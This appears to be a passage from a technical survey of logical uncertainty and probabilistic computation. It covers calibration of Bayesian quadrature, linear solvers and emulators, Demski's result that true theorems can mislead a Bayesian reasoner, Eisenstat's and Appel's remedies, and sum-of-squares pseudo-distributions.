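| Fixed at 1 | 0.029 | 17 | 0.0029 | 173 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.011 | 6.3 | 0.00033 | 20 |
| Cross-validation | 0.0056 | 3.4 | 0.000058 | 3.5 |
| Interior cross-validation | 0.0012 | 0.7 | 0.0000040 | 0.24 |

Fitting the variance scale by maximum likelihood helps, but the ratio of the error bar to the actual error still grows as the step length h shrinks. Naslidnyk and colleagues prove that, for a function with a continuous slope, the fitted variance scale times the number of steps tends to the integral of the squared slope. For x² this integral is 4/3, so the fitted error bar is about h^1.5/3. The actual error shrinks faster, in proportion to h².

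Cross-validation keeps the ratio nearly constant in this example. Interior cross-validation makes the error bar too small, and with a hundred steps the actual error is about four times the stated standard deviation. But the same fitted scale gives reasonable error bars for f itself. Halfway between two neighbouring points, the stated standard deviation is about 2.5 times the actual error with ten steps and 2.8 times with a hundred.

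The integral comes out differently because x² always curves upwards, so every trapezoid overestimates the area and the errors add up. Under the Brownian prior, errors in separate steps are independent and should partly cancel. A single scale factor cannot correct this false assumption of independence. A reasoner can therefore be well calibrated about individual values but overconfident about a total that depends on them all.

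Naslidnyk and colleagues prove theorems about individual values of random functions of varying smoothness. Their smoothness measure is 1/2 for Brownian motion and above 1 for functions with a continuous slope. The error bars shrink at the same rate as the errors for smoothness up to about 1 with maximum likelihood, 1.5 with cross-validation and 2 with interior cross-validation. For smoother functions within the range they studied, the error bars from the first two methods become too wide.

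A prior can also assume too much smoothness. Hennig and colleagues integrated the smooth function exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) using a prior that yields the trapezoid rule and another that strongly favours smooth functions. The smooth prior converged faster and gave better error bars. They then repeated the experiment with a jagged function drawn from the trapezoid prior. Because the function was drawn from the trapezoid prior, that prior was perfectly calibrated, while the smooth prior was badly overconfident.

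### Calibration in linear solvers

One can also treat partial computation as data when solving a large system Ax = b. The conjugate gradient method approaches the solution x in steps, using the remaining error to choose each direction. A Bayesian version places a normal prior on x and treats each step as revealing one linear combination of the entries of x.

Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, explain why this method is poorly calibrated. The search directions depend on b, which equals Ax, so they carry information about x. The updating formula ignores that information and treats the directions as fixed in advance. As a result, the estimate is typically much closer to the truth than the stated uncertainty suggests.

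Exact calculations with Gaussian processes take on the order of n³ operations for n data points. One way to avoid this is to solve the equations only partially and add the solver's uncertainty to the result. Hegde and colleagues prove that the final probabilities are calibrated if the solver is calibrated and its estimate is a linear function of the data plus a constant. They build such a solver from Gauss–Seidel iteration, an older method for solving linear equations. Calibration here is an average over problems drawn from the prior, so we can infer little from it about a function like x², which is far smoother than anything a Brownian prior would produce.

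Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne (2025), in *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG*, try to fix the calibration of the conjugate gradient version. An earlier fix ran extra iterations and used them to set the width of the posterior. This made the overall size of the uncertainty match the error exactly, but a calibrated method's error should sometimes be larger than the stated uncertainty and sometimes smaller. In 10,000 simulated problems with 100 unknowns each, the true answers fell in the tails of the stated distributions too often.

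The new method adds suitable random noise to the estimate, and Vyas and colleagues prove that the errors then have the right distribution. However, the proof covers a version that iterates until it has solved the system, when no uncertainty remains. In practice, the extra iterations have to stop earlier. In simulations, the results looked calibrated when the iterations continued until the remaining discrepancy was 0.001% of the size of b, but were still overconfident when the iterations stopped at 1%. The truncated method also assigns no uncertainty to directions it has not explored.

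Vyas and colleagues argue that when the result feeds into another calculation, using the extra iterations for calibration can be better than using them for a more accurate estimate. In a test of inferring a property of a porous material from simulated flow, their method gave a wider distribution than ordinary conjugate gradients did and put more probability near the true value.

### Emulators of slow simulations

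The online essay *Applications of logical uncertainty* uses protein folding to connect these methods to the general problem. A protein's chain of atoms and the laws of physics imply its folded shape, but an exact simulation would never finish. The author hopes to derive a prior over shapes from physics and logical uncertainty, then condition it on experimental results.

A more modest approach, already common, is to run a slow simulator at a few settings, treat its output as an unknown function of the settings, and use a Gaussian process to predict the output elsewhere. This substitute, called an emulator, takes little compute. It also shows where its predictions are most uncertain, which helps in choosing the next run. A commenter on the essay learned of the technique from the statistician Tony O'Hagan and believes climate modelling was its first application.

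Recent tests show that calibration remains difficult even with plenty of data. *Bayesian Treed Vecchia Gaussian Process Emulation via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses 56,277 runs of a deterministic storm simulator. An exact Gaussian process on that many runs would take about 10^14 operations, so the paper's emulator uses approximations. Its 95% intervals contain the simulator's output less than 95% of the time. The shortfall varies with the storm's settings and is larger where the output is above zero than where it is exactly zero. Even so, the emulator had the highest coverage of the methods that the study fitted ten times.

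Intervals can be good for a computed output but bad for what is inferred from it. In *Dynamic Emulation for Bayesian Inverse Problems in Spatiotemporal Mechanistic Models* (2026), an emulator's 95% intervals covered 98.8% of the simulator's output at the true parameter values. But the intervals for parameters inferred from data using the emulator were too narrow, because systematic error in the emulator shifted the inferred parameters in ways that its stated variance did not describe. When the researchers replaced the simulator's output with a draw from the emulator's own model, coverage of the parameter intervals rose to 93%. The trapezoid example has the same weakness, since its errors all have the same sign.

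*Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the stated uncertainty about an integral is right when the evaluations are noisy. The systematic error must be negligible compared with the effect of the noise, and the posterior variance must match that effect. When a deterministic function is evaluated exactly, there is no noise and all the error in the integral estimate is systematic, so these conditions can't be used to show that the stated uncertainty is right.

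One can also correct the intervals afterwards by comparing predictions with extra runs of the slow simulator and adjusting the widths. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) tests one such method, conformal calibration, on emulators that predict how physical systems evolve over a grid. For three of the systems, conformal calibration brought coverage close to the target at most grid points. Some patterns of error remained, such as a band where 90% intervals covered about 95% of outcomes. An average over the whole grid can hide such errors.

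### Why this does not extend to arbitrary sentences

These methods need little computation because each computed value is a linear fact about the unknown function, and normal distributions stay normal when one conditions on linear facts. Linearity can also help with logical statements. In the earlier prior over n programs, each output is an independent coin flip. If every theorem has a form like "an even number of programs 4, 9 and 20 print yes", then each theorem is a linear equation modulo 2. Solving n of these equations takes about n³ steps and leaves each output either certain or at probability 1/2. If the theorems use "or" instead, exact updating is #P-hard.

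The data also contain no quantifiers. Each one has the form "f(0.3) = 0.09", and under the Brownian prior any list of values at distinct points above 0 is possible, so there is no satisfiability problem to solve. A claim about every point is much harder to handle, even when it is very simple. Mahsereci and Karvonen note that conditioning on a function never being negative generally leaves no exact formula for the posterior, so researchers have to approximate it.

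The prior also leaves out the function's definition. Anyone who knows that f(x) = x² can deduce that the integral is 1/3, while the Brownian prior treats f as a random path. This resembles Good's Stooge, who let a statistician learn about pi by hiding what the number was. Hennig and colleagues suggest recovering some of the missing information from the source code, which a program can sometimes analyse to learn how smooth the function is. That would help the reasoner choose a better prior, but the reasoner would still ignore most of what the definition implies.

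Finally, a Gaussian process needs a covariance for every pair of values. For a smooth function, distance is a good guide to covariance because nearby inputs usually give similar outputs. The digits of pi have no known pattern of this kind, and two sentences of arithmetic can differ by one symbol and have opposite truth values. The discussion under *Applications of logical uncertainty* distinguishes guessing from nearby points from the original aim of a distribution over all mathematical statements. Using nearby points to build such a distribution would require knowing how strongly the truth of any sentence bears on that of any other, which is most of what a good logical prior was supposed to provide.

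## Can true theorems mislead a Bayesian reasoner?

They can. Someone who announces only true theorems can push a Bayesian reasoner's confidence in an open question as low or as high as they like, and reverse it repeatedly, by choosing which theorems to announce and in what order. Demski published this result in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) and credits the proof of its simplest version mainly to Garrabrant.

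The result holds for any prior P that meets three conditions. P must be computable, however long the computation takes. It must be propositionally coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability and respects "and", "or" and "not", but treats a sentence that begins "for every n" as a single unanalysed unit. It must also give every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) a positive probability, so that the reasoner can condition on any theorem it hears.

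These requirements are mild. They do not include full coherence with PA, which no program can achieve, and they take no account of how much computation conditioning requires. A reasoner who meets them also becomes certain of B after learning both A and "A implies B", which is the compromise that Mercier and colleagues suggested, so that compromise does not protect against trolls.

### Halving the odds

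Let x be a sentence that nobody has settled, to which the reasoner assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll first needs a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given x, i.e. P(t | x) ≤ 1/2.

The troll can always construct such a theorem, using a self-referring program like the one used to show that no computable prior is fully coherent with PA. The program, D, computes the reasoner's probability for "D prints 1" given x. If this probability is above 1/2, D prints 0, and otherwise it prints 1. Either way, the true statement about whether D prints 1 is a theorem, and its probability given x is at most 1/2.

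Demski and Garrabrant argue less directly. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. A program could then use P to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. (Both arguments assume that the reasoner's program outputs exact fractions. If it only approximates them, P(t | x) might come out slightly above 1/2, which hardly slows the troll down.)

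The troll does not announce t itself. It announces "x implies t", which is also a theorem because anything implies a theorem. This rules out only the case where x is true and t is false. The new odds of x are therefore

P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ 1/2 × P(x) / P(not x)

or at most half of the old ones.

Suppose that x starts at 0.8 and that the reasoner gives t an even chance whether or not x is true:

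| Case | At the start | After "x implies t" | After t as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| x and not t | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| not x and t | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| not x and not t | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 |

Hearing "x implies t" lowers the probability of x from 0.8 to 0.67. If the troll then announced t, the probability would go back to 0.8. Anyone who already knew t would learn nothing from the implication, so the trick works only if the troll withholds t.

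The troll can repeat the trick with a new program that uses the updated probabilities. The odds of x fall from 4:1 to at most 2:1, then 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 and 1:8, so after five announcements the probability of x is at most 1/9. After twenty, it is below one in 260,000.

A reasoner can reasonably lose confidence in a statement after learning what it implies. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, which implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this absurd may well trust the axiom less after learning of the implication. The troll's implications look the same to the reasoner, but they hold only because t is true, and they would still hold if x were false.

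### Raising the odds again

To raise the probability of x, the troll uses the same trick on not-x. It finds a theorem t for which P(t | not x) ≤ 1/2 and announces "not x implies t". Demski uses the equivalent form "r implies x", where r is the refutable sentence not-t. Updating on the announcement removes at least half of the probability of not-x and none of the probability of x, so the odds of x at least double. If x has probability 1/9, five such announcements bring it back to at least 0.8, and ten bring it above 99%.

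The troll can then lower the reasoner's belief in x again. If PA neither proves nor refutes x, and the prior gives positive probability to every propositionally consistent sentence, the troll can continue forever, and the belief never settles. The troll can also do this to many sentences at once while someone else announces theorems on their own schedule. In Demski's construction, at stage n the troll takes the first n suitable sentences, halves the odds of each n times, and then doubles them n times.

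The trick matters even if we care only about sentences that PA settles, because it works on those too until somebody finds the proof. Until then, a reasoner could be almost certain of a false sentence.

Demski is less concerned about an actual adversary than about a reasoner that searches for proofs itself. Such a reasoner could find proofs in a misleading order, and the three conditions don't rule this out.

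### Updating on provability instead

In Demski's original version, the reasoner conditions on "PA proves t" rather than on t itself, which he wanted for decision-theoretic reasons. The reasoner respects a provability logic called GLS, which has rules for statements of the form "PA proves t", including the rule that whatever PA proves is true. A program can always determine whether a statement follows from these rules, which is not the case for provability in PA. Separating a fact from the existence of its proof does not block the troll.

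If PA does not refute x, it cannot prove both "x implies y" and "x implies not y", since together they would refute x. Suppose that, given that PA does not refute x, the reasoner assigned a probability above 1/2 to "PA proves that x implies y" for every theorem y. For every refutable y, "not y" is a theorem, so the reasoner would have to assign "PA proves that x implies y" a probability below 1/2. A program could then once again separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the probability is at most 1/2 for some theorem y.

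The troll now shows the reasoner a proof that x implies y. Every case in which PA refutes x survives this news, because PA proves that a refuted sentence implies anything. At most half of the other cases survive, by probability. The odds of "PA does not refute x" therefore at least halve. Under the rules of GLS a true sentence is never refutable, so x can be no more probable than "PA does not refute x", and the troll can push x as low as it likes. (The post's own proof uses a lemma in which one inequality points the wrong way, but the theorem does not need it.)

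To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers the probability of not-x, which requires the reasoner to give some probability to PA proving x. This condition is slightly stricter than in the simpler version, where any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is enough. This is why Demski calls updating on the theorems themselves a little worse.

### Predicting the troll does not help

A reader of Demski's post asked what would happen if "not x implies t" always followed "x implies t". The two together amount to t, so in the example above the probability of x returns to 0.8. In general, after n such pairs the odds of x have changed by a factor of

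P(t₁ and … and tₙ | x) / P(t₁ and … and tₙ | not x)

and the three conditions set no bounds on this ratio.

Demski had hoped for a prior that could be misled only by a troll with more computing power than the reasoner. He soon found a simple troll that rules this out. It goes through all the theorems of PA, t₁, t₂ and so on, announcing "x implies t₁", then "x implies t₂", without looking at the reasoner's probabilities. The first n announcements multiply the odds of x by P(t₁ and … and tₙ | x).

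This factor must tend to zero. Each program in a series D₁, D₂, … computes and prints whichever of 0 and 1 the reasoner considers its less probable output, given x and the true outputs of the earlier programs. Given x, the reasoner therefore assigns the true outputs of the first n programs a joint probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. All these outputs are theorems, so they eventually appear on the troll's list.

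Demski uses Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare's older and more general proof that no program, even one that flips coins, has a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent extension of PA. If the factor stayed above zero, a program that drew truth values at random from P given x would have a positive chance. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes*, show that the chance of getting the first n truth values of such an extension right falls to zero as n grows, at a rate one can calculate in advance. Their proof resembles the series of programs above. They wait until enough probability has built up on the possible answers and then make the more probable half of them wrong.

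A reasoner with far more computing power than this troll could predict its announcements very accurately. But it could keep its belief in x only if its confidence in the coming announcements rose so fast that their joint probability stayed above zero, and a computable, coherent prior cannot do this. Demski concludes that any prior must be uncomputable, be incoherent, or never become sure of some simple patterns.

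A reasoner that has already proved t itself is safe from the troll, because "x implies t" then adds no information. But this defense works only if the reasoner searches for proofs in its own order, and that order might be misleading too.

The troll can keep the reasoner's belief in x swinging back and forth even if the reasoner eventually learns every theorem on the list. It can announce "x implies t" for a long run of theorems, then "not x implies t" for another long run, then go back to the first kind where it left off.

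### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presented in January 2018 Sam Eisenstat's method for keeping a Bayesian reasoner from being misled by true theorems. When the reasoner hears a theorem, it conditions on the fact that this sentence was the nth one announced, rather than on the theorem's truth.

This requires a prior over sequences of announcements. Eisenstat gets one from the version of Demski's random-theory prior that demands only propositional consistency:

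1. Draw sentences as Demski does, from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability, but reject only those that are propositionally inconsistent with the ones already kept.
2. Read the nth sentence kept as the nth theorem announced. The probability of x is still the chance that x appears anywhere in the sequence.
3. When a real announcement arrives, condition on that sentence being the next one in the sequence.

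Eisenstat's idea was to treat the order of the draws as the order of the announcements.

After n announcements, the reasoner expects the remaining sentences to be drawn from μ, excluding any that are inconsistent with those already announced. If the announcements have not yet settled x, the next sentence is x with probability at least μ(x), since excluding other sentences can only raise that chance. So the probability of x never falls below μ(x) and, by the same reasoning, never rises above 1 − μ(not x), whatever the troll announces.

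Suppose that μ puts 1% on each of 100 sentences: x, the theorems t₁ to t₄₉, and all of their negations. It puts so little on everything else that we can ignore it. At the start x has probability 1/2, because x and not-x are equally likely to come up first. Once the troll has announced "x implies t₁", x can also lose by not-t₁ coming up before it. With k implications of this kind, the probability of x is

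(1 − 1/2^(k+1)) / (k+1)

Under Eisenstat's prior, five implications lower the probability of x to about 16%, and all forty-nine lower it to 2%. Ordinary conditioning on the truth of the implications would lower it to 3% after five and to less than one in a hundred trillion after forty-nine. The drop is smaller under Eisenstat's prior because each implication only gives x one more competitor. The competitors' weights cannot add up to more than 1, which limits the damage the troll can do.

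### Why the beliefs settle

The reasoner's beliefs also converge. This is obvious for any sentence the announcements eventually settle, so the remaining case is a sentence x that they never settle. Some finite set of sentences includes x and not-x and covers so much of μ that x will almost certainly come up before anything outside the set. A commenter on the post works out how much coverage is enough. If μ(x) is 1% and the set covers 99.99% of μ, each draw produces x with probability 1% and a sentence outside the set with probability at most 0.01%, so x comes up before any outside sentence more than 99% of the time. The process then either keeps or rejects x, which fixes its truth value.

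A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so at some point the announcements rule out a combination for the last time. After that, an announcement can change the probability of x only through sentences outside the set. More than 99% of the time, these come up too late to affect it, so the probability can move by no more than a percentage point or two. A large enough set makes this movement arbitrarily small, so the probability converges.

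The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If they include every theorem of PA, the limit is fully coherent with PA. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility results, because no program can compute the limit, and the reasoner only has to compute its beliefs at each finite stage.

### What the prior costs to compute

A program can compute Eisenstat's prior in finite time to any stated accuracy. For Demski's original prior, it can only produce estimates that converge without any indication of how close they are.

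Suppose again that μ gives x and not-x 1% each. Each draw then settles x with a probability of at least 2%, so after 228 draws x has at most a 1% chance of being unsettled. One could simulate 2,500 random runs of that length and count how often x is settled as true, which gives a standard error of at most one percentage point. But in each run, the program has to check every new sentence for propositional consistency with all the earlier ones, which is NP-complete.

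The runs also get longer as μ(x) gets smaller. In the mathematician Jeremy Hahn's account of Demski's prior, μ halves with every additional symbol, so a sentence with 100 more symbols requires runs about 10^30 times as long. Although Eisenstat's prior is computable, simulating it directly takes far more than polynomial time.

### How much does the lower bound protect?

Since the values of μ add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a μ above 1%. For every other sentence, Eisenstat's guarantee does not prevent the troll from pushing the probability below 1%. The same holds for any positive threshold, because only finitely many sentences can have a μ above it. The beliefs still converge, but they may first swing across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

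This is especially awkward in arithmetic, which has many infinite families of sentences that seem to deserve equal treatment, such as the cases covered by a single proof by induction. Any choice of μ must favour a few members of such a family over all the rest, even if the reasoner has no grounds for doing so.

The bigger weakness is that the reasoner learns so little. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski calls the prior "dumb". Suppose somebody announces a thousand theorems of the form "program n prints yes", for n from 1 to 1,000. If μ treats each sentence and its negation alike, the reasoner still gives program 1,001 about an even chance of printing yes, because it expects the next announcement to come from μ whatever pattern the earlier ones followed. If a general law governs the programs, the reasoner will benefit only when somebody announces the law and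 connects it to the individual cases.

### Appel's pool of constraints

In February 2018, Alex Appel tried to let Eisenstat's reasoner learn such patterns. Garrabrant had already described a model for this, a modified version of Demski's prior developed with Demski and Benja Fallenstein. It draws programs at random, and each contributes a list of sentences, which may be infinite. This gives positive probability to infinite collections such as the axioms of PA. It also lets a reasoner come to trust a program whose earlier sentences have all turned out to be true.

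Adding programs of this kind to Eisenstat's prior would remove its main computational advantage. It may be impossible to tell whether a program will ever print x, so we would not know how many draws are enough to almost certainly settle x.

Appel therefore used programs that check lists of sentences instead of printing them. Each program, called a constraint, accepts or rejects a list within a time limit that depends on the list's length. One possible constraint rejects any list that contains both "program M prints the sentence φ on input n" and "not φ", which amounts to trusting M. Propositional consistency is another constraint, if the time limit is long enough. Eisenstat's prior is the case where it is the only constraint.

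The process keeps a pool of constraints and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random program. Add it to the pool if it accepts the list of sentences so far, at every stage of its growth, within the time limit.
2. Draw a sentence φ from a distribution that gives φ and not-φ equal weight.
3. Run every constraint in the pool on the list with φ added and on the list with not-φ added. Expel any constraint that runs out of time or rejects both.
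4. Some constraints now accept only φ and others accept only not-φ. Choose between φ and not-φ at random, in proportion to the total weight of the constraints on each side, and expel the losing side.

Appel first considered settling disagreements with a fair coin, but a program that searches long enough can always find constraints that fit the past perfectly and disagree about the next sentence, so a coin would get half of all such questions wrong forever. Weighting the choice should fix this. If the reasoner conditions on real theorems, a constraint that every theorem obeys keeps its weight, while each wrong constraint is eliminated after its first mistake. The total weight of the wrong constraints is finite and shrinks towards zero, so the correct ones should eventually dominate. Appel argued this informally and did not prove it.

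The design's time-limited constraints also let a reasoner be uncertain, as people plainly are, about whether a complicated formula of "and", "or" and "not" is satisfiable. Full propositional consistency would rule out that uncertainty.

Appel hoped that full propositional consistency would be unnecessary. A weaker constraint could reject any list that contains some premises, an implication from those premises to not-φ, and φ. With enough theorems, this constraint seemed sufficient to remove every contradictory list and make the beliefs coherent in the limit.

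Appel then found a fault, which appears when the list contains "a implies φ", "b implies not-φ", a and b. The weak constraint has accepted all four because the list does not yet contain φ or not-φ. When φ comes up, the constraint rejects φ because of b and not-φ because of a. The process then expels the constraint for rejecting both. A full consistency check would have prevented this by rejecting b.

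This trap never occurs in a list of real theorems, but it does occur in the random lists that define the reasoner's expectations if they continue long enough. So even when a correct rule has held in every announcement so far, the reasoner may still be nearly certain that it will eventually fail.

As one repair, Appel considered letting the process stop when both options fail, then rescaling the probabilities of φ and not-φ so that they add up to 1. A program could still approximate the result in a known time, though with very loose bounds. Appel suspected there was a more elegant solution.

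### Reasoning about why you were told

Eisenstat's approach applies a standard Bayesian remedy for selected evidence, which is to condition on having been shown it. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is and never reveals it, opens door 3. The host was certain to open door 3 if the prize was behind door 2, but had only a 1/2 chance of opening it if the prize was behind door 1. Conditioning on the host's choice therefore gives door 2 the correct probability of 2/3, whereas conditioning only on "the prize is not behind door 3" would give doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

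Eisenstat's reasoner has a single, crude model of the host, in which theorems come from μ. The obvious improvement is to consider many models of how the speaker chooses what to say, and to learn which of them is right. Demski argues in the 2020 post that this leads straight back to uncomputability. He considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and claims that no Bayesian listener can have all four of these properties:

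- The listener's hypotheses are rich: for every set of statements that some program could list, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
- The listener trusts the speaker, so that P(X | the speaker claims X) = 1.
- The listener's beliefs are minimally consistent, in that P(X) + P(not X) is at most 1.
- The listener's beliefs are computable.

Suppose that the first three hold and that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA in some fixed order. The listener gives this hypothesis a positive probability from the start. Every statement fits it, while hypotheses that predict anything else eventually fail, so after finitely many statements its probability is above 1/2. Under this hypothesis, the speaker will eventually claim every theorem, and the listener holds that whatever the speaker claims is true. Every theorem therefore already has a probability above 1/2, and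 by minimal consistency every refutable sentence has a probability below 1/2. If the listener's beliefs were computable, a program could use them to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

The hypothesis that causes the trouble is easy to simulate. A program can search through proofs and output each theorem it finds, with trivialities such as 1=1 in between. A reasoner can easily predict each next statement, but it can't work out everything that the series of statements will eventually imply.

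Demski calls the result a theorem or conjecture because he was not sure his first condition was strong enough. The argument works only if the listener assigns positive probability to one particular order of the theorems. A listener whose hypotheses are programs does this, because each program lists its statements in a definite order.

Eisenstat's reasoner has every property except the rich hypotheses. Demski does not prove that richer hypotheses would make the reasoner vulnerable to trolls again, but the result suggests that the reasoner's inability to learn patterns is closely tied to the computability of its beliefs.

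One commenter on the post blames the assumption that the speaker will be honest in everything they ever say. The commenter suggests that a listener could instead trust only what the speaker will say within the next 1,000 steps. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis cannot express even this, the commenter adds, because it would also have to predict everything else the listener observes. The listener would need an incomplete hypothesis, one that makes predictions about only some things. Demski finds it unsatisfying that such a listener could not even consider that a speaker might be perfectly honest. Another commenter thinks the real problem is the assumption that a listener can reason now about all of a speaker's future statements, honest or not. Demski replies that Bayesian probability cannot express that a hypothesis implies something the listener has not yet worked out.

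Demski points out that working out what the evidence implies can run into the P versus NP problem even when every hypothesis is a simple machine with a fixed number of states. A model is generally easy to run forwards, from hidden causes to the statements they lead to, but it can be very hard to run backwards. For example, a program can easily imitate a speaker who picks two large primes at random and announces only their product. But a listener who wants to know the primes has to factor the product, which is far harder than computing it.

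## Can weaker consistency make updating tractable?

Conditioning on a theorem about 300 programs was hard because the reasoner had to keep track of 2^300 possible lists of outputs. Suppose it instead checks its probabilities for consistency only within groups of three programs. There are 4,455,100 such groups, each with eight possible lists of outputs, so the reasoner needs fewer than 36 million numbers. The probabilities for overlapping groups must match on the outputs they share. This gives a system of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

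The resulting beliefs are cheap to compute, but they may not survive conditioning.

### Coherence within limits

Haim Gaifman proposed a standard of this kind in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His probabilities are local, covering only a finite set of statements that the reasoner is considering. As Seidenfeld and colleagues summarise it, the proposal restricts the rules of inference so that logically equivalent statements need not have the same conditional probability. Someone can then give "N is prime" and a complicated equivalent different values until they have worked out the connection. Elga and Rayo also keep coherence local. In their account, new obvious logical information becomes available as a person's attention shifts from one set of probabilities to another.

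A third version bases the standard on what the reasoner has found out so far. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* assumes a bookie who knows no more logic than the reasoner, and derives rules for the reasoner's probabilities. For example, if the reasoner has found that not-A leads to a contradiction, P(A) must be 1, and if it has found that A and B together lead to a contradiction, P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B). But some sets of constraints cannot be satisfied, for example if A and not-A both lead to contradictions.

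According to its abstract, Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updating them on observations. Christiano considers the main technical difficulty to be relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner to meet it, while still allowing useful inferences and correct updating.

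Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so ordinary observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. For example, people who count the tiles on a floor row by row get the same total as people who count column by column. Someone unsure whether the order of multiplication matters could take this as evidence that it doesn't.

Seidenfeld and colleagues consider weakened rules like Gaifman's still too strict, because a real person's limited reasoning need not match any of them. They also object that these proposals lack a decision theory, which Elga and Rayo's later work tries to supply. A more basic problem is that probabilities can pass every local check and still be inconsistent as a whole.

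### Three programs that all disagree

Suppose three programs each print yes or no, and a reasoner checks its beliefs for consistency only on pairs of programs. The reasoner is certain that each program's output differs from the other two. For every pair, it gives probability 1/2 to "yes, no" and 1/2 to "no, yes". Each of these distributions is valid, and any two agree on the program they share, since each program prints yes with probability 1/2 in both of its pairs.

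No joint distribution fits them. There are only two possible outputs, so at least two of the three programs must print the same one, and at most two of the three pairs can differ.

Now somebody runs program 1, and it prints yes. Conditioning within the pair of programs 1 and 2 makes the reasoner certain that program 2 prints no, and conditioning within the pair of programs 1 and 3 makes it certain that program 3 prints no. But the reasoner is also certain that programs 2 and 3 print different answers. Its beliefs about the three pairs already contradicted each other before program 1 ran, and updating on the result exposed the contradiction.

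The inconsistency here comes from the reasoner's own opinions about matters that no theorem has settled yet, and a prior consists mostly of such opinions. True theorems are always consistent with one another, since the actual outputs satisfy them all.

Checking groups of three would catch this error and some that involve many more programs. Suppose 101 programs are arranged in a circle, each supposedly certain to give a different answer from its neighbours. Any 100 of them could alternate between yes and no, so the contradiction appears only when all 101 are included. But the group of programs 1, 2 and 3 forces 1 and 3 to agree, and the group of 1, 3 and 4 then forces 1 and 4 to differ. Continuing around the circle, programs 1 and 101 must agree, although they are neighbours. Small groups can detect this contradiction because they overlap, which lets a conclusion from one group constrain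 the next.

### Testing with squares

The sum-of-squares method weakens consistency more systematically. The reasoner supplies averages, and the method tests whether any square has a negative average, which is impossible because squares are never negative.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three outputs, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If two outputs always differ, their product is always −1. The average of (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² is 3 plus twice the sum of the average products of the three pairs. Here every pair is believed to differ, so the result is 3 − 6 = −3. The average of a real number's square can't be negative, so the test rejects these beliefs without considering any complete list of outputs.

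In general, a degree-d pseudo-distribution assigns an estimated average, Ẽ[f], to every polynomial f of degree at most d in the outputs. It has to meet these conditions:

- Ẽ[1] = 1, and Ẽ[f + g] = Ẽ[f] + Ẽ[g], with constants multiplying through as usual.
- Ẽ[f²] ≥ 0 whenever f² has degree at most d.
- Ẽ treats each xᵢ² as 1, since every output is +1 or −1.

If the reasoner knows a theorem of the form h = 0, it can also require Ẽ[hf] = 0 for every polynomial f such that hf has degree at most d.

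Statements about a few outputs become polynomials of low degree, at most k for a statement about k outputs. For example, "program 1 prints yes" becomes (1 + x₁)/2, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the polynomial's estimated average serves as the statement's probability.

For 100 programs and degree 4, the reasoner must specify 4,087,976 averages, one for each product of up to four different outputs. It can test all the squares at once by checking one matrix with 5,051 rows. The number of averages grows roughly as n^d, and standard optimisation methods find suitable values, to any reasonable accuracy, in time n^O(d), which is polynomial for fixed d. At degree 2n, only genuine probability distributions satisfy the conditions, but the computation again takes exponential time.

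A low-degree pseudo-distribution can slightly exceed the limits that genuine distributions obey. In the example, a degree-2 pseudo-distribution can make every pair differ with probability 3/4. Each product then averages −1/2, and the square above averages 0. In any genuine distribution, the three probabilities of differing can average at most 2/3. Two pairs differ unless all three outputs agree, in which case none do, so the expected number of differing pairs is 2 × (1 − P(all agree)). Here that number is 3 × 3/4 = 9/4, which gives P(all agree) = −1/8.

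Degree 4 rules this out. The polynomial (1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/4 is 1 if all three variables agree and 0 otherwise, so it equals its own square. That square has degree 4, so the polynomial's estimated average can't be negative.

### What conditioning costs

Suppose the reasoner learns that program 1 prints yes. Let a stand for (1 + x₁)/2. Conditioning gives each polynomial f the new estimate

Ẽ[fa] / Ẽ[a]

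just as P(A and B)/P(B) does for ordinary probabilities. To be sure that the new estimate of a square, f², is not negative, we need Ẽ[f²a] ≥ 0. Since a is always 0 or 1, it equals a², so f²a is the same as (fa)². This is a square, but its degree is two higher than that of f². The old beliefs guarantee a non-negative estimate only for squares up to degree d, so the new ones guarantee it only up to d − 2.

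Each output the reasoner learns therefore uses up two degrees. A clause such as "program 4 prints yes, or program 9 prints no, or program 20 prints yes" needs a polynomial of degree 3, so learning it uses up six degrees. A reasoner who starts at degree 10 has degree 4 left after learning one such clause, and has no guarantee left after learning a second.

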